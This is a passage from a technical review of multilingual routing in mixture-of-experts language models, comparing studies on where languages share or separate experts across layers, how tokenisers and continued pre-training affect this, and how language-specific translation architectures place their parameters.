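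*Towards Democratizing LLMs*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports the same division in OLMoE checkpoints trained further on a different mixture of languages. The early layers contained general-purpose experts, and the later layers contained strongly language-specific ones. Low-resource languages tended to reuse the experts of high-resource languages, especially when the languages shared a script or were tokenized similarly. Since both studies start from OLMoE, their agreement is only weak evidence that the pattern holds in other models.

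The early and middle layers might have stayed shared because 35 billion tokens, equal to 0.7% of OLMoE's original training, was too little to change them. Routers settle early in training. Muennighoff and colleagues found that after OLMoE's first 20 billion tokens, up to about 60% of the selected experts matched those the finished model selects, compared with 12.5% by chance. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that routing stability reached 60% after a tenth of training and more than 95% by the end, and that repeating the same data made routing even more rigid.

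Inertia doesn't explain the differences between layers, though. In OLMoE's original training, routing in the later layers settled sooner than in earlier ones, and the first layer settled last. If routers that settled earlier were harder to change, the final layers should have changed least during continued pre-training, but their divergence changed most.

A comparison with a model trained on all the languages from the start would be more informative. In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of English and German models that would allow this comparison. One model in each pair trained on 400 billion tokens of English and then on 200 billion tokens of mostly German text, while the other trained on the combined data from the start. The two performed about equally well. If they also divided German and English among their experts in the same way,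 the order of training would matter little.

### Vocabulary overlap and language family

Khandelwal and colleagues compared the final-layer routing of 14 languages to see why some end up with similar experts. The 14 were the seven languages used in training plus Catalan, Estonian, Marathi, Slovak, Ukrainian, Dutch and Urdu. They also ran parallel Bible chapters through OLMoE's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and calculated how much of their token vocabulary each pair of languages shared.

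The rank correlation between vocabulary overlap and routing divergence was −0.56, so languages that shared more tokens generally had more similar routing. Other measures of language similarity correlated more weakly with divergence. The absolute values were 0.46 for geography, 0.36 for sound systems, 0.30 for syntax and 0.11 for language family. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and use similar experts. English and Dutch belong to the same family but share only about 9% of their tokens, and their routing differs considerably.

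These two examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Hindi and Marathi share tokens, but they are also closely related. English differs from most languages in the final layer, so its distance from Dutch may be due more to the dominance of English in the original training than to vocabulary.

Another reason the correlation for family is low is that only 12 of the 91 pairs formed by the fourteen languages belong to the same branch, such as Slavic or Romance. Even if close relatives always used similar experts, family could not explain the differences among the other 79 pairs. Czech and Slovak do have some of the most similar routing, as do Finnish and Estonian.

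Vocabulary overlap partly measures shared script. OLMoE has a vocabulary of 50,280 tokens and trained mostly on English, so its tokeniser probably breaks Hindi into very short fragments. The perplexity scores also suggest this. Before the extra training, the model could barely answer questions in Hindi, yet it predicted the next Hindi token more easily than the next English one, and a fragment of a word is much easier to guess than a whole word. Two languages written in Devanagari would share most of these fragments even if they had few words in common. Hindi and Urdu, a pair Khandelwal and colleagues don't discuss, would be a better test because they are very closely related but use different scripts.

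Still, there is good reason to expect shared tokens to affect the last layers. Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in OLMoE's later layers depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read. When languages share vocabulary, the model often predicts the same tokens in each, which would send text in those languages to the same experts.

### Routing by token identity

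An earlier study, *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), suggested that routing by language might largely be routing by token. Its language models had 32 experts per layer and were trained mainly on English and code. On parallel TED talk transcripts in 12 languages, the models tended to route both simplified and traditional Chinese to experts 5 and 16, and both Japanese and Korean to expert 14.

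The researchers then looked at individual tokens. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led", and other tokens were just as consistent. They called this context-independent specialisation. The model's tokeniser gives most languages different tokens, so a router that chose experts by token alone would still appear to separate languages.

Token identity doesn't explain all of Xue and colleagues' results. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese and almost none with Korean, yet its routing resembled that of Korean. Routing by token identity also depends on how a model was initialized. Xue and colleagues found it in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, whose developers had probably built its experts from copies of a dense model. Their plots show only the third mixture-of-experts layer, because they saw no significant differences between layers.

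Later work did find such differences. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B write hundreds of programs from a single prompt. They lined up the programs and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the experts selected at matching positions. These are the results for programs that compiled to different instructions:

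| Layer (of 40, counting from 0) | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 38 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Random selection would give 0.016. In the first layer, routing depends mostly on the token itself. By the middle layers, the same token more often goes to different experts, and different tokens in similar contexts more often go to the same experts. This pattern resembles the U-shaped curve for languages, although the experiment used only one programming task.

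### Training a few experts in the last layers

Khandelwal and colleagues used their findings to adapt the model to six of the additional languages, leaving out Dutch. They paired each with an "anchor", a language from the earlier training whose experts it was likely to share: Spanish for Catalan, Finnish for Estonian, Hindi for Marathi, Czech for Slovak, Russian for Ukrainian and Arabic for Urdu. They describe the languages in each pair as belonging to the same family, but Arabic and Urdu do not. Urdu is related to Hindi and shares a script with Arabic.

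To find an anchor's experts, the researchers calculated the gap in activation frequency between the two languages that activated each expert most often. For example, an expert that handled 18% of Hindi tokens and 12% of tokens in the next language would have a gap of six percentage points and count as Hindi-specific. They selected the experts in the last two layers with a gap of more than one point, usually five to seven per layer. They then trained these experts and the two layers' routers on about 300 million tokens of the new language.

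A second version also trained five shared experts per layer, the ones with the highest average activation frequency across the seven languages. The table gives average MultiBLiMP scores for the six new languages.

| What they trained | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 76.9 |
| Random experts | 73.8 |
| Language-specific experts | 78.7 |
| Top 20 language-specific experts per layer | 77.7 |
| Language-specific and shared experts | 83.6 |
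| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6 |
| The whole model | 89.7 |

Training language-specific experts gave a score 4.9 points higher than training the same number of random experts, mostly because training random experts lowered the score. Compared with no further training, training language-specific experts raised the score by only 1.8 points, and the score for Marathi fell by two.

Training the shared experts as well added another 4.9 points. Training more language-specific experts instead did not help, so the number of trained experts alone cannot explain the improvement. However, the shared experts are also used most often, so they are trained on more of the new text and affect more of the model's output. Khandelwal and colleagues don't report training the shared experts alone, so the language-specific ones may contribute little. The best method that trained only part of the last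 two layers updated less than 2% of the model's parameters and scored within a point of training every expert in those layers.

Training shared experts can also lower scores in other languages. In a longer run with 800 million tokens, five of the six adaptations lowered no earlier language's score by more than two points. But adapting the model to Marathi lowered the Russian score from 96.0% to 71.1% and the Czech score from 94.0% to 74.4%, while Hindi lost only 1.9 points. Training the whole model on Marathi hardly affected Russian or Czech. The researchers overlook this result when they write that the selective method largely preserves the earlier languages.

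### What "routing collapse" means for Hebrew and Japanese

Bar Joseph and colleagues call the narrowing of non-English routing near the output "deep-layer routing collapse". "Collapse" usually means a training failure in which a few experts receive nearly all tokens. The narrowing here is milder, and it affects Hebrew and Japanese much more than English.

The team measured this with routing entropy and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The Gini coefficient is zero if all experts receive the same number of tokens and approaches one if a single expert receives them all. In the made-up layer with four experts, it is 0.25 for English and 0.58 for Bengali. In the last layers of the original models, the Gini coefficient rose sharply as entropy fell.

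To classify experts, the researchers compared an expert's average routing weight in Hebrew, $a_{\text{he}}$, with its weight in English:

$$\mathrm{LSI} = \frac{a_{\text{he}} - a_{\text{en}}}{a_{\text{he}} + a_{\text{en}}}$$

An expert counts as Hebrew-specific if its score is above 0.1, English-specific if it is below −0.1, and shared if it is in between. The threshold is low, since an expert with weights of 1.1% in Hebrew and 0.9% in English reaches it.

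Even two samples of the same language would differ somewhat, so the researchers describe a control in which they split each language's text at random and compare the halves as if they were two languages. A gap between Hebrew and English matters only if it is clearly larger than the gap between two halves of English. They report no figures for this control in their results section. With 1,300 passages per language, random variation is probably small, but the control can't show whether the gap between Hebrew and English comes from tokenisation, because both halves of a language use the same kinds of tokens.

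### What each kind of training repaired

Bar Joseph and colleagues continued the pre-training of both models on mostly Hebrew text. They also trained a version of Nemotron by supervised fine-tuning, which normally teaches a model from example requests and answers. For Japanese, they examined two models that other developers had built from the same Qwen3 base. Swallow had undergone continued pre-training, while Shisa had received only supervised fine-tuning.

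| Model | Language | Narrowing in the last layers | Language-specific experts | English-specific | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | Hebrew | Sharp | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, continued pre-training | Hebrew | Reduced | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, original | Hebrew | Sharp | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, fine-tuning | Hebrew | Largely gone | 2 | 3 | 123 |
| Nemotron, continued pre-training | Hebrew | Largely gone | 0 | 1 | 127 |
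| Qwen3, original | Japanese | Sharp | 25 | 36 | 67 |
| Swallow, continued pre-training | Japanese | Largely gone | 23 | 20 | 85 |
| Shisa, fine-tuning | Japanese | As in the original | – | – | – |

Continued pre-training reduced the narrowing in every case. Fine-tuning reduced it in Nemotron but not in Qwen3, so the results don't support a general rule that fine-tuning leaves the last layers unchanged. The models also differed in language, training data and developer. The expert counts are less reliable than the entropy curves because they average over unrelated experts in different layers.

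After continued pre-training, the routing entropy of Hebrew rose above that of English in nearly every layer of Nemotron and most layers of Qwen3. Load balancing may explain much of this, because its penalty favours spreading the most common language most widely across experts, and that language was now Hebrew. Routing changed much less when Bar Joseph and colleagues ran a trial without the penalty. The higher entropy may therefore reflect the new mixture of languages rather than better processing of Hebrew.

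The test scores do not clearly show that repairing the narrowed routing improves a model. Nearly all of Nemotron's gain on Hebrew tasks after continued pre-training came from Israeli trivia, where its score rose from 58.1 to 72.1. The model could have learned those facts from the new text even if its routing had not changed.

Bar Joseph and colleagues also attribute uneven results after fine-tuning to narrowing that remained in the last layers. That is possible for Shisa, which gained 8.5 points on Japanese science questions and lost 9.3 on maths. But fine-tuning had largely removed the narrowing in Nemotron, and its results were more uneven. It gained 12 points on Hebrew maths and lost 18 on a test of common sense.

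The two studies seem to show opposite changes. Khandelwal and colleagues found that languages diverged more in the last layers after continued pre-training, while Bar Joseph and colleagues found that Hebrew and English became more alike. This is probably because they compared different sets of languages. In the original OLMoE, the languages other than English shared a small group of experts, and continued pre-training separated them. The seven training languages form 21 pairs, 15 of which don't include English, so this separation can raise the average divergence even while the gap with English narrows. It can't show up in a comparison of only Hebrew and English.

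### Do the first layers separate languages?

In Khandelwal and colleagues' version of OLMoE, routing differs least between languages in the first layer. In Qwen3 it differs more in the first layers than in the middle, and in GPT-OSS it differs most near the input. The discrepancy may come from the measure used, the models and their training data, or the tokeniser.

Khandelwal and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence without normalising it for entropy, which can hide differences in layers where routing weights are nearly even. Chen and colleagues also used unnormalised divergence and still found the U-shape in Qwen3. Their result doesn't rule out this problem in Khandelwal and colleagues' analysis, because they applied the divergence to the experts the router selected rather than to routing weights over all experts.

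That choice can change the result completely. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and selects eight per token. Every English token gives a weight of 0.020 to each of the same eight experts and 0.015 to each of the others. Finnish does the same with a different eight. English and Finnish tokens would then never use the same expert, but the measures would give very different figures:

| Measure | Result | Maximum |
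|---|---|---|
| Plain divergence of routing weights | 0.003 | 0.69 |
| Entropy-normalised divergence of routing weights | 0.55 | 1 |
| Plain divergence of selected experts | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Bandarkar and colleagues found a U-shape for French and Chinese in OLMoE using normalised divergence, which is some evidence that the measure matters in OLMoE itself. The other ten languages may also have differed from English in the first layer, since a curve loses its U-shape if divergence stays high in the middle layers.

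The choice of divergence measure also affects which layers are adapted. *RA-MoE* adapts the layers where normalised divergence is lowest, which are in the middle of the model. If it used Khandelwal and colleagues' plain divergence instead, it would start with the first layer.

Some of the disagreement, however, must come from the models rather than the measure. Phi-3.5-MoE shows little separation in its first layer even with normalised divergence, and Bar Joseph and colleagues report an early drop in cosine similarity for Qwen3 but not for Nemotron.

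Training data could be one reason Qwen3 and Nemotron separate languages near the input more than OLMoE does. Qwen3 was trained on 119 languages and Nemotron on 20, while OLMoE was trained mostly on English. A router that rarely receives other languages gets little training signal to separate them early. But if multilingual data increased early separation, continued pre-training in other languages should have raised divergence in OLMoE's first layer, and it fell slightly. The training may have been too short, or the plain measure may have missed the change.

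OLMoE's first layer also settles unusually slowly, which Muennighoff and colleagues could not fully explain. Still, its router can distinguish kinds of text, since one of its experts processes nearly every token from arXiv papers.

The tokeniser is a plausible cause because first-layer routing can depend strongly on the token. A tokeniser with a large multilingual vocabulary gives each language many whole words of its own, which the first router can send to different experts. A small English-centred vocabulary breaks other languages into short fragments that may carry too little information for the router to distinguish the languages. Phi-3.5-MoE's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens is even smaller than OLMoE's, while Qwen3 has about 152,000 tokens and GPT-OSS about 201,000. Nemotron is an exception, with a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens but no reported early drop in similarity.

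The measure is the most likely of the three reasons why Khandelwal and colleagues saw so little separation in OLMoE's first layer, and it is also the easiest to test. Researchers could run the same parallel text through OLMoE and Qwen3 and calculate all three measures in the table above. If OLMoE showed a U-shape with normalised weights or selected experts, most of the disagreement about this model would be resolved.

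Separating the effect of the tokeniser from that of the training data would require new models. Four small ones would be enough for a first test, one for each combination of tokeniser (English-centred or multilingual) and training text (mostly English or evenly mixed), and otherwise identical. Both models with the multilingual tokeniser should separate languages in the first layer if the tokeniser is responsible, while both models trained on mixed text should separate them there if the data are responsible.

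A simpler test could use existing models and Serbian, which uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Changing a text's script replaces nearly all its tokens but keeps the language and meaning. If first-layer routing differed between the two versions about as much as it does between two languages, the router there would be responding to tokens rather than language.

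## Models designed with language-specific and shared parts

The router in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model receives no language label, and load balancing limits how far it can separate languages. Some translation researchers instead built models that receive a language label, have separate parameters for each language, and learn during training where to use them. These models don't need load balancing, so if they also end up with separate parameters near the input and output, load balancing cannot be the only reason for that layout. Google's researchers applied task-level routing to a whole encoder or decoder at a time, so their work doesn't test this.

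### Gates between shared and separate parameters

In 2021, Zhang, Bapna and colleagues, in *Share or Not?*, added a choice between two matrices to the layers of a translation model. All languages share one matrix, and the other belongs to a single language ℓ. If *z* is the output of an attention or feed-forward step, the model computes

$$y = g\,W_{\ell}\,z + (1-g)\,W_{\text{shared}}\,z$$

The gate *g* is either 0 or 1, and the model sets it for each token from the token's hidden state. Training also adds a penalty that holds the use of language-specific matrices to a budget *b*. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024), which applies the method to speech, gives a formula for the penalty. For *N* tokens that each pass *M* gates, it comes to

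$$L_g = \left|\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m(t) \;-\; b\,\right|$$

With 12 gates and a budget of 0.25, the average token should use its language's own matrix three times. The penalty does not depend on where in the model those three gates are, so the researchers set the amount of language-specific computation and training determines its position. The penalty also applies if the model uses less than its budget, so the method cannot show that a model needs no language-specific parameters.

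Translation was best when 10 to 30% of the computation was language-specific and that part was in the top layers, the bottom layers or both, in the encoder and decoder. This broadly matches the layout that learned routers produce, but it does not show whether a model needs separate parameters at both ends. Translation from one language into many gained more than translation from many into one. That fits the routing in Google's and Meta's models, which separated languages most clearly in the decoder.

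The gates show where a model uses language-specific parameters, but not necessarily where it should store them. According to *Condensing Multilingual Knowledge with Lightweight Language-Specific Modules* (2023), the original method reused one set of language matrices throughout the encoder or decoder. In that paper's tests, giving each sub-layer its own matrices raised the average gain over the baseline from 0.28 to 0.88 points. It also roughly doubled the number of parameters, so the improvement may come from size alone.

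Elbayad and colleagues later used a similar gate in a mixture-of-experts translation model to balance the experts against a feed-forward network shared by all tokens. The gate selects tokens that need the experts' extra capacity, regardless of language, so its use would not directly show where languages separate.

### Sub-networks for each translation direction

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language Specific Sub-network for Multilingual Machine Translation*, added no parameters. Their method, LaSS, starts from a dense multilingual model and finds the weights that matter most for each translation direction:

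1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on that direction alone, which tends to enlarge the important weights and shrink the others.
2. Rank the weights by size and discard the smallest.
3. Record the remaining ones as the direction's mask.

The researchers then continue training the original model on all directions together, but each batch comes from one direction and updates only the weights in that direction's mask. Two directions share a weight if both masks contain it. The model could therefore separate languages in any layer, down to single weights.

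In tests on 18 languages paired with English, LaSS raised the average score from 20.4 to 21.6 BLEU in a smaller model and from 23.5 to 24.1 in a larger one. In the smaller model, the translation directions with the most data gained 1.7 points and those with the least gained 0.7. Random masks lowered the smaller model's average by 2.4 points, so the choice of which weights to share matters.

Lin and colleagues measured where the masks differed by calculating, for each layer, the share of one mask's weights that another mask also contained. They used a model trained on eight languages paired with English, with 70% of the weights removed for each direction. In general, the masks differed more in the bottom and top layers than in the middle, but those for the feed-forward networks differed most in the middle layers of the encoder and near the top of the decoder.

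This exception matters because experts replace only the feed-forward network. The decoder result agrees with the routing in Meta's translation model. The encoder result can't be compared directly with Google's or Meta's work because neither plotted routing in the middle of the encoder. However, it doesn't fit a steady change from language-specific to shared routing as the encoder reads a sentence.

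The measure may also distort comparisons between layers. Lin and colleagues describe a single ranking of the model's weights, which would keep a larger share of the weights in layers where they are larger. Two random masks would share 50% of their weights in a layer that keeps half, but only 20% in a layer that keeps a fifth. A layer could therefore appear more language-specific only because fewer of its weights were kept.

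Swapping masks gave a clearer result. To translate French into Chinese, a pair absent from the training data, the researchers combined the encoder mask for French to English with the decoder mask for English to Chinese. This gave 32.0 BLEU, compared with 5.5 for the ordinary multilingual model, which often wrote in the wrong language. Replacing the French encoder mask with a Czech or Spanish one reduced the score only to 30.5 or 30.9, but using a Spanish decoder mask reduced it to 7.1.

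In LaSS, the decoder depends heavily on the target language's parameters, while the encoder can work almost as well with another language's. The wrong decoder mask probably does damage partly by making the model write in the wrong language, as Qwen3 did when Chen and colleagues masked its late experts.

### Searching for the layers that should depend on language

Pires, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Language-Specific Layers for Multilingual Machine Translation*, let a model choose between whole layers. Their model translated between ten languages and had 16 encoder layers, followed by a separate three-layer decoder for each target language. During the search, each encoder layer combined three options:

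$$h_i = w_i^{\text{shared}}\,F_i(h_{i-1}) + w_i^{\text{source}}\,F_{i,s}(h_{i-1}) + w_i^{\text{target}}\,F_{i,t}(h_{i-1})$$

Here $F_i$ is a layer that all languages share, and $F_{i,s}$ and $F_{i,t}$ are the layers that belong to the source language *s* and the target language *t*. The three weights are positive, sum to one and change during training. After this training, the researchers kept the option with the largest weight in each layer and trained the resulting model from scratch.

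The search made layers 3 and 4 depend on the source language and layers 13 to 15 on the target language. The other 11 layers, including the first two and the last, were shared. The researchers compared this layout with several others using chrF, which is like chrF++ but doesn't count whole-word matches.

| Language-specific encoder layers | chrF | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 299 million |
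| Source 3–4, target 13–15 (chosen by the search) | 46.4 | 441 million |
| Source 1–2, target 15–16 | 46.3 | 413 million |
| Source 1–3, target 14–16 | 46.2 | 470 million |
| Source 3–4 only | 46.1 | 356 million |
| Target 13–15 only | 45.8 | 385 million |
| Source 13–15, target 3–4 | 45.2 | 441 million |
| None, but wider layers | 46.5 | 509 million |

The layout from the search scored 0.9 points above the baseline. Initialising it with the weights of a trained baseline model raised the gain to 1.3 points. The wider model scored about as well as the searched layout did without this initialisation, but it used 296 million parameters for each translation, compared with 186 million for every other model in the table.

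The swapped layout is the best test of position because it has as many parameters as the layout found by the search. It scored 1.2 points lower and fell below the baseline. Layers for the source language therefore belong near the encoder's input, and layers for the target language near its output. Their exact positions hardly matter, since moving either group one or two layers towards the ends changed the score by at most 0.2 points.

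None of these comparisons tests language-specific layers in the middle of the encoder. In the closest test, Pires and colleagues added language-specific layers from both ends inwards. Scores rose up to four such layers and then fell, apart from an outlier at 12. This suggests that some layers should be shared, but adding layers from the middle outwards might have produced a similar curve.

The search weights are also less decisive than the final layout suggests. The weight of the shared option stayed about the same throughout the encoder, and it was the largest in the middle because the source weight had already fallen and the target weight had not yet risen. In layers 3 and 4, the source option had the largest weight by only a small margin.

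The late encoder layers depend on the target language here, whereas Meta's encoder ended with similar routing for all languages. The results can differ because Meta kept the target language out of the encoder, while Pires and colleagues put a target-language tag in the source sentence. Their model also had only three decoder layers, which favored beginning the translation in the encoder. When they replaced the separate decoders with a shared one, the search made five encoder layers depend on the target language instead of three. The position of target-specific parameters therefore depends on which parts of the network receive information about the target language and on the decoder's capacity.

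Pires and colleagues also tried making only part of each selected layer language-specific. Separate feed-forward networks gave 46.3 chrF and added 95 million parameters, while separate attention gave 45.9 and added 48 million. The gain per added parameter was almost the same, so the higher score alone is not a strong argument for feed-forward experts.

*Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (2020) compared the two stacks more fairly by adding language-specific layers to either the encoder or the decoder at equal size. With 540 million parameters, the encoder version scored 17.1 and the decoder version 17.3. With 920 million, they scored 17.5 and 17.8. The decoder's advantage is small, and the comparison doesn't show which layers within a stack need separate parameters.

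Giving a language its own layers can also keep it from benefiting from training on other languages. Pires and colleagues trained a version with a shared decoder, using only pairs that included English or two languages from the same group. On pairs not used in training, this model scored 46.4 chrF when translating from Swahili into European languages, compared with 23.5 for a fully shared model. From European languages into Swahili, it scored only 11.7, compared with 34.2 for the shared model. The layers used for translating into Swahili had been trained only on translations from English, and the researchers suspect that these layers could not handle other source languages.

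### Language-family experts in the last layers

Language models with both language-specific and shared parts usually start from a trained dense model. In *Efficiently Democratizing Medical LLMs for 50 Languages via a Mixture of Language Family Experts*, Guorui Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied routing in a model with language-specific experts and found that languages shared much of their routing in the earlier layers and separated in the later ones. They therefore put experts only in the last layers of their medical model and kept the rest dense. Each expert serves a family of languages, so covering another language does not require another expert.

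The observation behind this design is closer to Khandelwal and colleagues' result for OLMoE than to the U-shaped curve for Qwen3. Testing a model with experts only in its last layers can show that experts help there, but it can't rule out that they would also help in the first layers.

### More new experts in some layers than in others

In *Less, but Better*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead varied the number of new experts from layer to layer. Their method, LayerMoE, adds languages to a dense model such as the 24-layer Qwen1.5-1.8B. Each original feed-forward network becomes a frozen expert, and the new experts learn from text in the new languages. A second stage trains the routers to send text in English, Chinese and Spanish, which the model already handled well, to the original expert.

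To decide how many experts a layer should have, the researchers take random tokens in different languages and calculate the average cosine similarity of their hidden states just before the router. If $S_i$ is the similarity in layer *i* and δ is the total number of experts, the layer gets

$$N_i = \left\lceil \frac{1/S_i}{\sum_j 1/S_j}\,\delta \right\rceil$$

If the method divides eight experts among three layers with similarities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the first layer gets four experts and the others get two each. In Qwen1.5, the method put more experts in the shallow and deep layers than in the middle ones.

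The similarities may have little to do with language, even though this layout looks like that of a learned router. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues compared random English tokens with each other, similarity rose and fell across the layers much as it did between languages. The formula therefore largely measures how alike any two tokens are in a layer. Subtracting the English–English similarity would better isolate the effect of language. The similarity between languages was also high in the last few layers, where the routers of mixture-of-experts models usually separate languages most.

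The researchers tested two groups of new languages, with 2 billion training tokens per language. The first group was Greek, Hungarian and Turkish, and the second was Bengali, Hindi and Nepali. The table gives average scores on four multiple-choice tests. "Old" refers to English, Chinese and Spanish. In seven layers, LayerMoE also uses a classifier that identifies tokens in the old languages and sends them directly to the original expert.

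| Placement | New experts | First group | Old | Second group | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 28.9 | 46.5 | 27.4 | 46.5 |
| Two per layer | 48 | 33.8 | 45.3 | 29.5 | 45.5 |
| Five per layer | 120 | 34.5 | 45.4 | 29.8 | 45.7 |
| More towards the output | 96 | 34.1 | 45.6 | 29.3 | 45.7 |
| Random, with classifier | 48 | 34.1 | 45.7 | 29.2 | 45.9 |
| LayerMoE without classifier | 48 | 34.6 | 45.3 | 29.5 | 45.4 |
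| LayerMoE | 48 | 34.7 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 46.1 |

LayerMoE added 48 new experts and slightly outperformed a model with 120 new experts spread evenly across its layers. The fairest test of its layout, however, compares LayerMoE without its classifier to a model with two new experts in every layer. With LayerMoE's layout, the new languages scored 0.8 points higher in the first group and the same to two decimal places in the second.

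LayerMoE looks better when compared with random placement, which it beat by 0.6 points in the first group and 0.7 in the second. But random placement was a weak baseline in the second group, where it did worse than an even spread despite having the classifier. In the first group, about 90% of the full method's advantage over two experts per layer came from one test, Belebele, and the other three scores changed by less than 0.3 points.

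The layout that favours the later layers adds one expert to each of the first six layers and seven to each of the last six. It has twice as many new experts as LayerMoE but scored 0.5 and 0.3 points lower than LayerMoE without the classifier. This is modest evidence that new languages also need capacity in the early layers, which the medical model does not provide.

The position of the classifiers also affected the scores. In the first group, the old languages scored 45.8 with the seven classifiers in the layers where old and new languages were most similar, 45.3 with them in random layers and 45.0 with them in the least similar layers. Where the hidden states of old and new languages are alike, a router can easily send English to new-language experts that have never trained on it. This comparison keeps the number of classifiers fixed, so it is better evidence that layers differ than the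 small gains from moving experts.

On a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, LayerMoE's advantage over two experts per layer shrank to 0.2 points for both old and new languages, even with the classifier. Zhang, Liang and colleagues say they don't yet understand why the improvements vary between tests and languages.

They also did not try the opposite layout, with most of the new experts in the middle. This would only require allocating experts in proportion to $S_i$ instead of $1/S_i$, while keeping the total at 48 new experts. If that model learned the new languages clearly less well than one with an even spread, the case for separate parameters near the input and output would be much stronger.

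## What shared routing shows about shared representations

When Bandarkar and colleagues link their U-shaped curve to earlier work on dense models, they write, "If the representations are aligned, the routing would also be." This doesn't imply the converse, so similar routing for French and English isn't enough to conclude that a model represents them alike.

A router is a fixed function of the hidden state, so if two languages go to different experts, their hidden states must differ. This makes the evidence from the ends of the model stronger than the evidence from the middle. Separate routing near the output proves that the hidden states differ there, though not by how much. We would expect shared routing in the middle if the hidden states were alike, but it could have other explanations.

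Even the inference from similar hidden states to shared routing is certain only when the states are identical. Zhang, Liang and colleagues reasoned that because a router is essentially a linear transformation, layers with similar hidden states across languages need fewer new experts. But they measured similarity over the whole hidden state, most of which has no effect on routing.

### The directions that do not affect routing

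In OLMoE, each router linearly maps a hidden state of 2,048 numbers to 64 scores. This map discards at least 1,984 dimensions, so two hidden states can differ by any amount in the discarded directions and still get exactly the same scores.

The true number is at least one higher. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that adding the same amount to every score changes neither the softmax nor the top *k*. Only differences between scores matter, and 64 scores have 63 independent differences.

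Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and a router uses the first two as its scores. The states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) get the same scores. The state (3, 2, 0) gets scores that are both one point higher, so its routing weights are the same too. The routing depends only on the first number minus the second.

| Model | Length of hidden state | Experts per layer | Directions that can affect routing | Share |
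|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 63 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 127 | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2,880 | 32 | 31 | 1.1% |

If the difference between OLMoE's representations of an English sentence and its French translation pointed in a random direction, about 3% of the difference's squared length would lie in directions that can affect routing.

Real differences are not random, so it matters where a model keeps information about language. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split the hidden state *h* into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that does not. They decompose the router's matrix *W* to find the directions it responds to, collect those as the columns of a matrix *V*, and compute

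$$h_{\text{visible}} = V V^{\top} h, \qquad h_{\text{blind}} = h - h_{\text{visible}}$$

By construction, $W h_{\text{blind}} = 0$. The selected experts still process both parts.

Ye and colleagues then tested how much each part reveals about a token's language in six models, including Qwen3, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. In every layer of every model, most of the information about language was in the blind part. The gap was largest in the middle layers, where the visible part contained very little language information, and narrowed in the earliest and final layers. This result, which comes from single tokens rather than averages over sentences, agrees with the U-shaped curve. It also shows that the middle layers still represent a token's language even though their routing is shared, in directions that do not affect the choice of experts.

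The visible part is a small fraction of the hidden state, so it should contain less of almost any kind of information, which weakens the comparison. Ye and colleagues don't report testing a random set of directions of the same size, which would show how much of the gap comes from size alone. But size can't explain why the gap varies with depth, because every mixture-of-experts layer in a model has the same number of experts.

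The blind directions also change from layer to layer. The blind part of a token's hidden state predicted its first-choice expert in the next layer 65 to 75% of the time, compared with about 35% for the visible part. Information that has no effect on one router can therefore affect the next, so similar routing over many layers is better evidence of similar hidden states than similar routing in one. The 28 layers that Bandarkar and colleagues steered in Qwen3 have up to 3,556 visible directions in total, more than the hidden state has dimensions. OLMoE's 16 routers have at most 1,008, so even if two languages had matching routing in every layer, their hidden states could still differ in about half their dimensions. These counts are only a rough guide because the hidden state changes between layers.

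### Small differences at the cut-off

Different routing can overstate a difference just as similar routing can hide one. What matters is the gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out:

$$\gamma = s_{(k)} - s_{(k+1)}$$

Labzin and colleagues prove that the selection stays the same as long as every score changes by less than half this gap. The narrower the gap, the smaller the change in the hidden state that can swap an expert.

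Suppose a layer sends each token to two of four experts. An English token with scores of 2, 1.01, 1 and −1 goes to experts 1 and 2, and its French translation, with scores of 2, 1, 1.01 and −1, goes to experts 1 and 3. The Jaccard similarity of the two selections is one third, although each expert's routing weight differs by at most about 0.002 between the tokens and the divergence between the two sets of weights is practically zero.

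Over thousands of tokens, random swaps of this kind would mostly cancel out, but a small, consistent difference would change how often an expert is selected. If French text always lowered the score of expert 2 by 0.02, the router would send every French token with a narrow enough gap to another expert, and expert 2's activation frequency would fall. Measures based on selections, such as those of Chen and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, are more sensitive to such shifts than averages of routing weights. None of these studies reports how wide the gaps usually are, although anyone with the router scores could calculate them.

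### What averages over a sentence hide

Bandarkar and colleagues averaged routing over each sentence, which would hide the difference if English used one expert for nouns and another for verbs while French used the same two the other way around. Chen and colleagues averaged over all the text in a language, which discards even more detail.

A perfect swap is unlikely in a layer with 128 experts, because the proportions would have to match by coincidence. Shared tokens are a more likely problem. Punctuation, numbers and names are often the same in both languages, and if they go to the same experts, they make the averages more alike even where the translated words go to different experts. A simple check would be to recompute the averages without the tokens that appear in both versions of a sentence.

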